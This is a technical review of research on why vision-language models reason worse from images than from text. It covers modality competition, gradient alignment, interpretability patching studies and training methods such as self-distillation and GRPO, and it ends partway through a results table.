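The theorem is an attempt to explain a result from Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* On Kinetics, a dataset of human action videos, a network trained on the video frames alone classified 72.6% of videos correctly. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and a record of motion between frames lowered it to 70.0%. The larger networks generally overfitted, meaning they fitted the training videos better but new videos worse, even though they could have matched the frames-only network by ignoring the extra inputs.

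To compare modalities, the researchers define an overfitting-to-generalisation ratio:

$$\text{OGR} = \left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right|$$

Here $\Delta G$ is the fall in loss on held-out data between two points in training, and $\Delta O$ is the growth in the gap between held-out and training loss. For example, if the training loss falls by 0.5 and the held-out loss by 0.3, the gap grows by 0.2 and the ratio $\Delta O/\Delta G$ is 0.67. If the held-out loss falls by only 0.1, the ratio is 4. On Kinetics, sound overfitted the most and video frames the least, so no single training schedule suited both.

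The researchers then gave each modality its own loss and put less weight on losses that overfitted. The sound loss received a weight of 0.014 and the frames loss 0.630, with the rest going to the combined loss. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, or 75.8% when they updated the weights during training. This supports their explanation better than the learning curves do, because it shows that changing the balance between the losses affects accuracy. Ordinary joint training can also outperform a single modality. On a set of sound events, it scored 36.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.1 for the best single modality.

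In the theorem, the network fails to learn useful features from one modality. The video experiments show a different problem, in which the network learns details of the training data that do not help with new videos.

### From classifiers to VLMs

The theorem does not directly cover a VLM whose language backbone was trained first. It analyses competition between modalities in a network that starts from random weights, where neither modality has an established advantage and a tiny lead decides the outcome. In a VLM, text starts with an advantage. Huang, Lin and colleagues explicitly exclude pre-trained encoders from their analysis. Their network also processes the two inputs separately until the final sum, whereas a VLM combines them earlier.

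The training examples also differ. In the theorem, every example contains both inputs, so the model can fit the label using one and learn nothing from the other. In Text+Image supervision, each example presents the problem in only one format, so solving the text version does not remove the loss on the image version. This mechanism therefore cannot explain why models trained that way generalise poorly from images. It better fits training in which the text repeats the image, such as Ye and colleagues' plots with captions that gave away the answer. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) likewise treats imbalance in jointly trained classifiers and excessive reliance on text in VLMs as different failures with the same name.

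Deng and colleagues offer a theorem about VLMs themselves. Suppose that the training data contain $N$ text-only examples and $M$ multimodal ones. Under certain assumptions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected losses have these upper bounds:

$$\text{text: } \varepsilon_{\text{text}} + \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + s \qquad \text{multimodal: } \varepsilon_{\text{multi}} + \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + s$$

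The first term in each bound is the error of the best available model, $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is a cross-modal error, and $s$ shrinks as the total amount of data grows. If 90% of the examples are text-only, the cross-modal error has a weight of 0.1 in the text bound and 0.9 in the multimodal one. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is why models favour text.

The argument has two gaps. A higher upper bound does not prove that the actual loss is higher, and a higher loss on multimodal data does not by itself make a model follow the text when the text and image conflict. The theorem also pools all the data, so its bounds would be the same whether the model learned from text first, images first or both together.

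Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training order more directly in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*. They trained small transformers to label a new item by matching it to labelled examples in the prompt. The models first learned this from one artificial modality and then received a second through an adapter, much as a VLM adds images to a language backbone. The first modality had 8,192 classes, but 256 were enough for the second. When the models trained on both from the start, the asymmetry reversed, and performance became more sensitive to the variety of data in the second modality.

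The first modality therefore had an advantage because the model learned it first. But learning it first also helped the model learn the second, because it could reuse a skill it already had. This is closer to the text-to-image transfer that Park and colleagues want than to competition, although the task involves matching synthetic vectors and doesn't require long chains of reasoning.

Other work is less favourable to training on one modality first. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that this approach produces representations that miss information available only from combining the inputs. Its experiments use closely related inputs, such as stereo images, so applying the conclusion to text and images is an extrapolation. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) reports that some separate training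 before joint training helps audio-visual classifiers combine their inputs, but that too much reduces the benefit.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tests training order on a much larger scale, with one trillion tokens of language, image-understanding and image-generation data. Training on all three together beat each of the six possible sequences on visual tasks. Keeping 12.5% of the earlier data in later stages helped only slightly. By contrast, *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) argues that joint pretraining on image and text tokens makes competition worse. Both could be right, since joint training might create conflicts and still work better than separate stages. None of these results predicts whether a VLM trained on text first will generalise from SIMPLE images to HARD ones.

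### The gradient alignment score

Park and colleagues measure whether an update that helps with SIMPLE images also helps with HARD ones. A gradient has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let $g_S$ and $g_H$ be the average gradients on SIMPLE and HARD images when the model solves the problem directly from the image. The gradient alignment score is

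$$\frac{\langle g_S, g_H \rangle}{\langle g_H, g_H \rangle}$$

The numerator is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The denominator is the squared length of the HARD gradient. The researchers calculate the HARD gradient only for this measurement and do not train on it.

Park and colleagues compress gradients with billions of entries to 4,096 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show how the score works. If the HARD gradient is (2, 2), its squared length is 8.

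| SIMPLE gradient | Inner product with (2, 2) | Alignment score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| (3, −1) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| (6, 2) | 16 | 2.0 | 0.89 |

A score of 1.0 means a very small step on SIMPLE images lowers the HARD loss as much as a step on HARD images would, even if the gradients point in different directions. A negative score means the SIMPLE step raises the HARD loss. The gradient (6, 2) points the same way as (3, 1) but is twice as long, so it moves the weights twice as far. This doubles the score but doesn't change the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction.

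This interpretation follows from a first-order expansion. Let $L_H$ be the average loss on HARD images, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ the step size. A step of plain gradient descent on an example with gradient $g$ changes the HARD loss by

$$L_H(\theta - \eta g) - L_H(\theta) = -\eta \langle g_H, g \rangle + O(\eta^2)$$

Averaging over SIMPLE examples turns $g$ into $g_S$, and averaging over HARD examples turns it into $g_H$. The ratio of the two average changes is then

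$$\frac{-\eta \langle g_H, g_S \rangle + O(\eta^2)}{-\eta \langle g_H, g_H \rangle + O(\eta^2)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\langle g_S, g_H \rangle}{\langle g_H, g_H \rangle} \quad \text{as } \eta \to 0$$

For example, with a step size of 0.01, an update using the gradient (3, −1) lowers the HARD loss by about 0.04, and an update using the HARD gradient lowers it by about 0.08.

The theorem holds only for vanishingly small steps. With larger steps, the $O(\eta^2)$ terms matter, and their size depends on how sharply the loss curves. Park and colleagues' proof bounds these terms by assuming that the loss is Lipschitz, which limits its slope but not its curvature. For example, the slope of $\sin(100x)/100$ always stays between −1 and 1, but it can change from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.03. The bound needs a smooth loss, whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Despite this error, the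 theorem still holds for vanishingly small steps if the loss is differentiable at the current weights. But without smoothness, the proof gives no guarantee for steps of a realistic size.

### Allowing for the Adam optimiser

Park and colleagues trained their models with Adam. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones.

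This can change which updates lower the HARD loss. If the SIMPLE gradient stayed at (3, −1) for many steps, Adam's update would be close to (1, −1). The inner product of (1, −1) with the HARD gradient (2, 2) is zero, so the update would not lower the HARD loss to first order, even though the ordinary score is 0.5. Steady gradients of (3, 1) and (6, 2) would both produce updates close to (1, 1), despite their different scores.

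The researchers therefore add a version of the score that uses Adam's updates. Saving Adam's running averages would have taken another 138 gigabytes for each saved copy of the model, so they estimate the averages from the SIMPLE image gradients at that point in training. The real averages also include gradients from earlier steps and from the text and conversion examples, so this version is still an approximation.

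### What the measurements found

On Consecutive Table Readout, Mix had higher alignment scores than Image or Text+Image while gradients were large. Its loss on HARD images fell steeply at first and kept falling. On Table Readout, Mix+ scored higher than Mix, and Align-Mix+ scored higher than Mix+ early in training, when gradients were large. In each case, the method with better alignment was also more accurate on HARD images. The Adam version of the score showed similar patterns on both tasks, as did cosine similarity on Table Readout.

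Park and colleagues emphasise alignment when gradients are large because training can then lower the loss more. But the score already includes the length of the SIMPLE gradient. A small step lowers the HARD loss by the score multiplied by the step size and the squared length of the HARD gradient.

The score can therefore rise even when a SIMPLE gradient step lowers the HARD loss by less. Suppose that the SIMPLE gradient stays at (3, 1) while the HARD gradient shrinks from (2, 2) to (1, 1). The score doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, but the step lowers the HARD loss by half as much. A model that is already good at HARD images may have a small HARD gradient, which could raise its score. The cosine results make this explanation less likely on Table Readout, because cosine similarity does not depend on the length of either gradient.

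The score also measures only how useful the direct image solutions are at a given point in training. Mix includes text and conversion examples too, which may themselves lower the HARD image loss. A higher score for Mix suggests that these examples make the direct image solutions more useful, but it does not measure any direct effect of the text and conversion examples on the loss.

### Separating conversion from reasoning

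To find out what the model learns from each kind of example, Park and colleagues track three losses on HARD problems.

| Loss | What the model receives | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | The image and an instruction to convert it | The text version |
| Solution from image and text | The image and the correct text version | The chain of thought and answer |
| Solution from image | The image only | The chain of thought and answer |

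On Table Readout, Mix and Mix+ had similar conversion losses. Learning to convert SIMPLE images was therefore enough for the model to convert HARD ones, and adding HARD text made no clear difference. But Mix had a much higher loss than Mix+ when solving the problem from the image and the correct text. Imperfect conversion cannot explain this gap because Mix already had the text, so it had not learned the reasoning that HARD problems require.

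The researchers also switched one run from Mix to Mix+ partway through, without resetting the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. The conversion loss barely changed, but both solution losses fell sharply and approached those of Mix+. This is the strongest evidence in the analysis because it shows the effect of changing the training data within a single run. The reasoning the model learned from HARD text examples also helped it solve HARD images.

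Align-Mix+ began its main phase with lower losses on conversion and on solving from image and text, because it had already been trained on both using SIMPLE problems. It finished with a lower loss than even Image-via-Text+ on solving from image and text, and its loss on solving directly from the image was lower than Mix+'s.

The three losses followed similar patterns on Visual Analogy, but the conversion result supports a weaker conclusion there because Mix+ converted fewer than half of the HARD puzzles correctly, compared with nearly all of the HARD tables. The similar conversion losses for Mix and Mix+ on the puzzles suggest that HARD text does not improve conversion, but they are not evidence that SIMPLE examples are enough to master it.

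Low losses also do not guarantee correct answers. They measure how well the model predicts each token when given all the correct earlier tokens. When the model writes its own solution, one mistake can make every later step wrong. The losses are useful for separating the skills involved, but they may not reflect the accumulated errors that make long problems difficult.

### How much alignment explains

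Calculating the alignment score requires HARD images with worked solutions, which Mix+ and Align-Mix+ are meant to do without. A developer with a small set of such images could use the score to monitor training, but could also simply test the model on them. The score would be more useful if it predicted success before accuracy on HARD images began to differ.

The evidence that alignment causes better generalisation is weak. It comes from a few runs on two table tasks with one model, and each change in supervision affected both alignment and accuracy. Better alignment may help the model learn to solve HARD images, or learning a more general procedure may improve both alignment and accuracy.

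*OmniTaskonomy* (2026) provides broader evidence on the related question of whether training on image-to-image tasks improves a model's understanding of images. Across 133 pairings of such a task with an understanding skill, gradient alignment had a correlation of 0.529 with the improvement after training, so it accounts statistically for about 28% of the variation. The pairings are not independent, because they reuse the same 19 tasks and seven skills. The correlation makes alignment a plausible sign of transfer but, again, does not show that alignment causes it. A more direct test would keep the types of supervision the same, select examples that raise the alignment score, and check whether accuracy on HARD images improves.

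## Studies of what happens inside the models

Researchers change a trained model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, and record how its answers change. They do this to find where in the network errors on image problems arise, which scores and losses cannot show. Several of these studies give a similar explanation, that visual information becomes usable only after the layers that should have used it for reasoning. The evidence for this is good for some older models on simple questions, but weaker for models and tasks in general.

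### Circuits, activation patching and back-patching

A circuit is a small set of components, usually attention heads and single neurons, that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. For example, a circuit for adding 56 and 14 might contain heads that move information about the digits to the last position in the prompt and neurons that raise the score of "70" there.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause an answer. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as three runs. Suppose an image shows three bananas and the question is how many there are. In the clean run, "3" scores 4 points higher than "4". In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the image activations, and the difference falls to −1. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one component to its clean value. If the difference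 rises to 2, that component has recovered 60% of the loss:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{4 - (-1)} = 0.6$$

Back-patching copies activations from a later layer of a model into an earlier one. For example, researchers can run Qwen2-VL-7B on an image, save the image activations from around layer 20, and run the model again with those activations replacing the ones around layer 15. If the model miscounted the objects in the image on the first run but counts them correctly on the second, the later activations held something useful that the model normally produces too late.

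An attention map shows where a model draws information from, but not whether that information changes the answer. Lau and colleagues found that SFT lowered the attention Qwen3-VL-8B gave to image tokens but raised its accuracy on mathematics problems given as images. Interventions such as activation patching test cause and effect directly, but they can mislead because the patched activations may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

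### Separate circuits for text and images

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for five paired tasks.

| Task | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A picture of the objects |
| Arithmetic | A calculation with two-digit numbers | The same calculation, printed |
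| Ordering | A description of four coloured objects in a row | A picture of the scene |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A picture of the scene |

Accuracy was higher with text in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the average gap across all 15 was about 13 points.

To find a circuit, the researchers paired each prompt with another that had a different answer. They used gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if a component took its value from the other prompt, then ranked the components by the estimated change.

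They tested each circuit on separate prompts by keeping its components and replacing all the others with their values from the paired prompt. Let $D$ be the score of the right answer minus the score of the other prompt's answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

where "none" means that every component has been replaced. If $D$ is 5 for the full model, −5 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that scored above 80%. On average, text circuits contained 7% of the components and image circuits 15%.

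They then divided each circuit by position into a data part (the image or its text equivalent), a query part (the question) and an answer part (the last position). Overlap is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either circuit, adjusted so that 0% is the level expected by chance.

| Part of the circuit | Overlap between text and image | Faithfulness after swapping the part |
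|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0% | Falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Stays high |
| Answer | 38% | Stays high |

Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between images and text, for example by keeping the query components found with images while the model worked on text. Swapping the query or answer components made little difference, so the different components evidently do similar work. The researchers conclude that the gap comes mainly from how models process the data itself.

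The swaps locate a difference between how the models process images and text, but they do not prove that it causes the performance gap. A model may need different components for image patches and words even if it solves both versions equally well. Pixtral-12B counted more accurately from images (66.1%) than from text (49.3%), and its image and text data circuits also hardly overlapped.

### Moving late image activations into earlier layers

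Nikankin and colleagues found that image activations grow more similar to those of the matching text as they pass through the layers, but much of this happens after the question and answer positions have already taken information from them. A more direct test was back-patching, which copies late image activations into earlier layers. It raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text.

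The improvement was uneven. Pixtral-12B gained 17.8 points on sentiment, and without that case the average gain would be about 3.7 points. Gemma-3-12B gained only 1.5 points on ordering, where its gap was 30.1 points. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each model and task and reported the best, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be with layers chosen in advance.

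Back-patching also gives the image activations extra passes through some layers, so the extra computation could explain the benefit. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, although two of the models already scored 99% on text arithmetic and had almost no room to improve. Repeating the procedure on images lowered accuracy in all but one case, so extra passes alone do not help.

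The method also raised the three models' scores by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs. Timing therefore seems to account for part of the gap, but most of it remained even with the best choice of layers.

### Recognising an image too late to recall facts

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested the same idea on factual questions. To say which country a photographed glacier is in, a model has to recognise it as, for example, the Perito Moreno Glacier and then recall that this glacier is in Argentina. In the text-only models they examined, early layers do much of the recall at the token positions of the glacier's name. If a VLM recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, it has already passed the early layers it needs for that recall.

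The researchers compared 14 VLMs with their text backbones or, if a VLM had no separate backbone, with the same model given text. They kept only questions where the VLM had correctly identified the image's subject, and 11 of the 14 still did worse when given the image than when given the subject's name. For five models, they also trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the subject from the activations at the question's positions.

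| Model | Accuracy from name | Accuracy from image | From name, with CoT | From image, with CoT | Subject identifiable in early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 | Poorly |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 | Poorly |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 | Poorly |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 | Well |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 | Well |

The delay appears in the three models with large gaps but not in the two with little or no gap. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the two models' much more extensive training on images, so attaching an image encoder to a language model does not have to cause late recognition.

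They then intervened in the LLaVA models on 100 questions per model that the VLM got wrong and its backbone got right. Copying the backbone's early-layer outputs for the name into the VLM corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%.

The 35% figure is probably too high, because the method used the position where the copied outputs pushed the VLM most strongly towards the backbone's answer, which was always correct on these questions. The weak result for back-patching is also some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which timing is the only problem, because moving the model's own image activations to earlier layers should then have helped more.

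In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, back-patching also added only 0.3 to 2.4 points on factual recall. Some of the gap they found on this task may come from models failing to recognise what the images show. Gemma-3-12B lost 14 points in their test but none in Venhoff and colleagues' test, which excluded images the model could not identify.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning should help a model that recognises things late, because once the model has written a thing's name, it can process that name as text from the first layer. With CoT, Pixtral-12B improved from 36% to 48% and overtook its backbone. But among the three LLaVA models, the gap to the backbone halved for one, stayed the same for another and widened for the third. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had shown no delay, gained 15 points, so CoT must also help for other reasons.

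### Image representations that change little

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) explain the delay differently in *Process then Retrieve*. They argue that image activations arrive almost fully processed, and that the model uses its early and middle layers to process the text before retrieving the relevant information from the image. Their main experiments used PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, and 100 to 200 images, with captions or the question "How many objects are in the image?" as prompts.

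The image activations changed little from one layer to the next, especially in the first ten layers, but small changes can add up. If each layer's output had a similarity of 0.95 to the previous one, and the changes were unrelated, the similarity to the starting activations after ten layers would be about 0.6.

The researchers therefore also copied activations from layers 2–4 into the last three layers. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities do not change. The mean divergence was 34.23 when they copied text activations and 0.20 for image activations. Qwen2-VL-2B and the larger PaliGemma2-10B showed the same pattern.

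This comparison is uneven because the text patch includes the last position, and the model computes its next word directly from the final activation there. Replacing that activation with an early one will usually ruin the output. Image positions affect the answer only when other positions attend to them, and few layers remain in which this can happen. A low divergence could therefore mean that the image activations had barely changed, or that the model was no longer using them.

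Other results in the study favour the second possibility. Copying early image activations into the middle layers produced a larger divergence, 0.89. In PaliGemma2-10B, copying text activations from layers 18–22 into the last of its 42 layers lowered the right answer's score by only 0.21 points, compared with 16.70 for activations from layers 2–6. The text positions seem to have held most of the information needed to answer the counting question by about halfway through the network, which does not fit well with retrieval near the end.

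The researchers also switched off the attention heads that attended most to the image, and another VLM judged the answers.

| Heads switched off | Captions judged accurate (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 68 |
| 5 | 81 | 72 |
| 10 | 78 | 72 |
| 20 | 66 | 68 |

Shanbhag and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that removing the heads reduces accuracy. That holds for captions, but accuracy on questions rose and then returned to its starting level. With 100 to 200 samples, a 4-point change is 4 to 8 answers and could easily be chance.

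### Internal changes after training on images

Lau and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-8B before and after reinforcement learning on problems that it had solved as text but failed as images. They wanted to know whether the training helped images activate the model's existing text reasoning.

One study compared a vision-language model's activations at the last position on text problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The main directions of these differences define a "reasoning subspace". For each image prompt, the study then measured the length of the activation's projection onto this subspace, divided by the activation's full length. This ratio rose from 0.315 before training to 0.377 afterwards, and the model was more likely to answer correctly on images with a higher ratio (a correlation of about 0.4).

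The link to reasoning is only indirect, and the researchers accept that the method does not identify reasoning mechanisms causally. The subspace may partly represent the instruction to show working. Training on the same problems as text also raised the share for image prompts, to 0.356. SFT left the share almost unchanged, at 0.317, but improved accuracy on images by 6.2 points, so accuracy can improve without much change in the share.

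Their patching experiment is stronger evidence. They put the trained model's image activations into the untrained model, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 images from 70.9% to 75.2%. Training had therefore made the image activations more useful even to an unchanged backbone. But the fully trained model scored 82.4%, so the new image activations account for only 4.3 of the 11.5 points gained. Much of the improvement probably came from changes in how the backbone reasons.

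### Combining facts from different modalities

*Compose and Fuse* (Yucheng Wang, Yifan Hou and colleagues, ICLR 2026) concludes that the main barrier to multimodal reasoning is integration rather than perception. The researchers tested four models that accept text, images and audio on simple logic puzzles. For example, a model might be given the fact that Bob is curious and the rule that curious people are purple, and have to conclude that Bob is purple. The rules were always text, but the facts could be sentences, recordings or diagrams.

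The study used six kinds of puzzle, with 1,000 examples per condition. They differed in whether the modalities repeated one fact, gave alternative routes to the answer, formed a chain, included irrelevant facts, contradicted one another or each supplied a necessary fact. Alternative routes helped slightly, with an average accuracy of 98.7%. When all three modalities repeated one fact, accuracy was 90.7%, which was 5.7 points lower than with text alone.

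| Average accuracy (%) | All facts as images | All facts as audio | All facts as text | Facts spread across all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant fact among irrelevant ones | 65.3 | 74.7 | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Three necessary facts | 73.2 | 82.4 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

The last row is the best evidence for a problem with integration. Average accuracy was 21 points lower when models got one of three facts from an image than when they got all three that way, even though they had less to read visually. The drop ranged from 0.9 points for Phi-4 Multimodal to 37.6 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

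The models recognised the facts almost perfectly when that was their only task. Asking them to list the facts first and then reason in a separate step also improved accuracy substantially, much as transcription does with printed problems. But the diagrams were deliberately simple, so perception may still be the main barrier with more complex images.

The researchers trace part of the problem to the first few layers. They changed the temperature of attention, which controls how evenly a head spreads its weight. At a temperature of 1.8, a 90% to 10% split of attention becomes about 77% to 23%. Raising the temperature in the first four layers improved Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy, while changes in middle or late layers had little effect.

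They conclude that the model combines modalities early and in a biased way, which appears to contradict the idea that it uses images too late. The two accounts may be compatible, because spreading attention more evenly could also let the text positions take in visual information sooner. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Shared representations of the task

A vision-language model can represent a task in the same way for images and text. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave models text examples such as "Greece : Athens" and saved the activation at the separator before an answer. They then inserted this single vector, called a task vector, while the model processed an image with no instructions. If the vector represents "name the capital", the model should name the capital of the country in the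 image.

Across six tasks of this kind, Idefics2 answered correctly 51% of the time with the inserted vector, 18% when the same text examples came before the image, and 1% with no examples. Vectors from its text-only backbone worked just as well, at 52%. A function learned from text can therefore operate on an image, which is evidence against the idea that the backbone cannot apply its existing skills to visual information.

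The task also became identifiable at a similar point, about halfway through the layers, whether Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 text or image examples. This is evidence against a general delay in processing images, although it concerns the task and not the contents of the picture. The task vectors grouped by task, while the embeddings of the images and words remained separate. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' swaps, where text and images could share the query and answer parts but not the data part.

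Visual information also reaches the text positions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced an image with noise and inserted the activations at the text positions from a run with the real image. This fully restored the answer on questions about spatial relations and object locations. By contrast, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that inserting activations only at the text positions changed at most 2% of answers in nine models.

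The first study suggests that the difference arises because text activations can determine the answer when the image is noise, but have less influence when a real image competes with them. Its patches cover every layer, so they show that the information arrives but not when.

### Task difficulty

None of these studies compares easy and hard versions of the same task. Nikankin and colleagues used four objects in their ordering task because three made it too easy and five lowered accuracy too much. They left out complex visual reasoning because open models did too poorly on it for their circuits to be meaningful. Shanbhag and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not vary image complexity or question type. *Compose and Fuse* changes how facts combine, but most of its puzzles need only one step of reasoning.

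The studies therefore help to explain the text-image gap, but they do not test why a model trained on SIMPLE images fails on HARD ones. Late visual information would not easily explain that failure. In Consecutive Table Readout, the model writes out one cell at a time, so a delay in processing the image should affect the 8th cell about as much as the 28th. Back-patching a model trained only on SIMPLE images would test this directly. If late information causes the failure, accuracy should improve much more on HARD images than on SIMPLE ones.

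## Trials of training methods that reduce the gap

Further training can close much more of the text-image gap than back-patching does, at least on pictures of printed problems. Researchers have tried five training methods on general-purpose VLMs. Most use the model's performance on text as a source of examples or as a target. Two train mainly on pictures of text, so their value depends on whether the improvement carries over to diagrams, charts and photographs.

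### Copying the model's own text solutions

Sun and colleagues, who attribute the gap to skipped working, train a model to write from an image what it already writes from text. They call this self-distillation, because the same model supplies the solutions and learns from them. It has three steps:

1. Give the model each training problem as text and save its written solution.
2. Discard solutions with a wrong final answer.
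3. Pair each remaining solution with an image of its problem, and fine-tune the model to write the solution when given the image.

The researchers used about 7,000 problems from either GSM8K or MMLU. They left the image encoder unchanged and trained the language backbone with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a fixed network. Each run took two or three hours on one GPU.

| Model and training set | Test | Text before | Image before | Text after | Image after |
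|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 93.56 | 30.71 | 94.09 | 92.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | MMLU | 78.44 | 71.01 | 75.49 | 72.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMLU | MMLU | 78.44 | 71.01 | 72.20 | 71.73 |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | MMLU | 59.83 | 33.93 | 75.16 | 68.00 |
| InternVL3-8B, MMLU | MMLU | 59.83 | 33.93 | 73.60 | 72.45 |

The first row shows the method's best result, a 62-point improvement. But the step-by-step cue had already raised the same model's score to 86.96%, so a better prompt provides about nine tenths of the improvement.

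Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU reduced its gap on that benchmark from 7.43 points to 0.47, mostly because its accuracy on text fell by 6.24 points. Its accuracy on images rose by only 0.72. Text accuracy fell even though the model's text answers grew from 39 words to 262 on average. Sun and colleagues describe this drop as the one exception to their finding that training largely preserved text skill, but training on GSM8K also lowered the model's MMLU text accuracy by 3 points.

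After training on GSM8K, InternVL3-8B improved on MMLU both when the questions were given as text and when they were given as images. Its text score rose by 15 points, and its answers to the text questions grew from about 5 words to 120. The model seems to have learned to show its working in general, which also helped with the image questions.

The improvement also transferred between subjects. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU reduced its gap on GSM8K from 62.85 points to 8.57. The training did not damage performance on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures that Sun and colleagues used to check for forgetting. In the version that puts the question inside the image, no trained model's score changed by more than 1.33 points, and no change was statistically significant. In the version with the question as text, InternVL3-8B improved by about 7 points.

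Sun and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using Qwen3-VL-8B and GSM8K. Training only the image encoder raised accuracy on images to 85.29%, and training only the backbone raised it to 92.72%. Keeping the wrong solutions lowered the score by 1.29 points, which they take as a sign that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. However, the model solves about 94% of GSM8K problems as text, so there were probably few wrong solutions to keep. Without answer checking, the method might work much less well on problems the model often fails. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

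### Training on problems the model solves only as text

Lau and colleagues' method, TIGER, starts with about 45,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem as text and as an image. TIGER keeps only the problems that the model solves as text but fails as an image, so each model has its own training set.

The researchers then train on the images with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For each image, the model writes a group of solutions. Each solution earns a reward for a correct answer and for following the required format. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group to calculate its advantage:

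$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Suppose the model writes four solutions in the right format and only the first is correct. The rewards for the answers are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct solution has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the first solution more likely and those of the others less likely.

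For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left[\rho A_k,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\right]$$

minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The clip function limits $\rho$ to a narrow range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a successful solution gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, which prevents one lucky solution from changing the model too much.

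If all four solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all four right in 81% of groups ($0.95^4$). GRPO therefore works best on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

### Fine-tuning, preferences and rewards

Lau and colleagues compared GRPO with three alternatives on the same problems. SFT trains the model to copy its correct text solution when given the image, much like self-distillation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both the correct solution from text, $a^+$, and the wrong one from the image, $a^-$. With $\pi$ for the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original and $x$ for the image, its loss is

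$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\mu\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls as the correct solution becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. The third alternative is GRPO on the same problems given as text.

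The researchers tested four models on two sets of printed problems, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, and on four benchmarks that include diagrams and other pictures: MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and EMMA. The following improvements are averages across the models.

| Training method | Printed problems (points) | Benchmarks with pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on images | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| DPO on images | 4.1 | 0.9 |
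| GRPO on text | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| GRPO on images | 9.9 | 3.8 |

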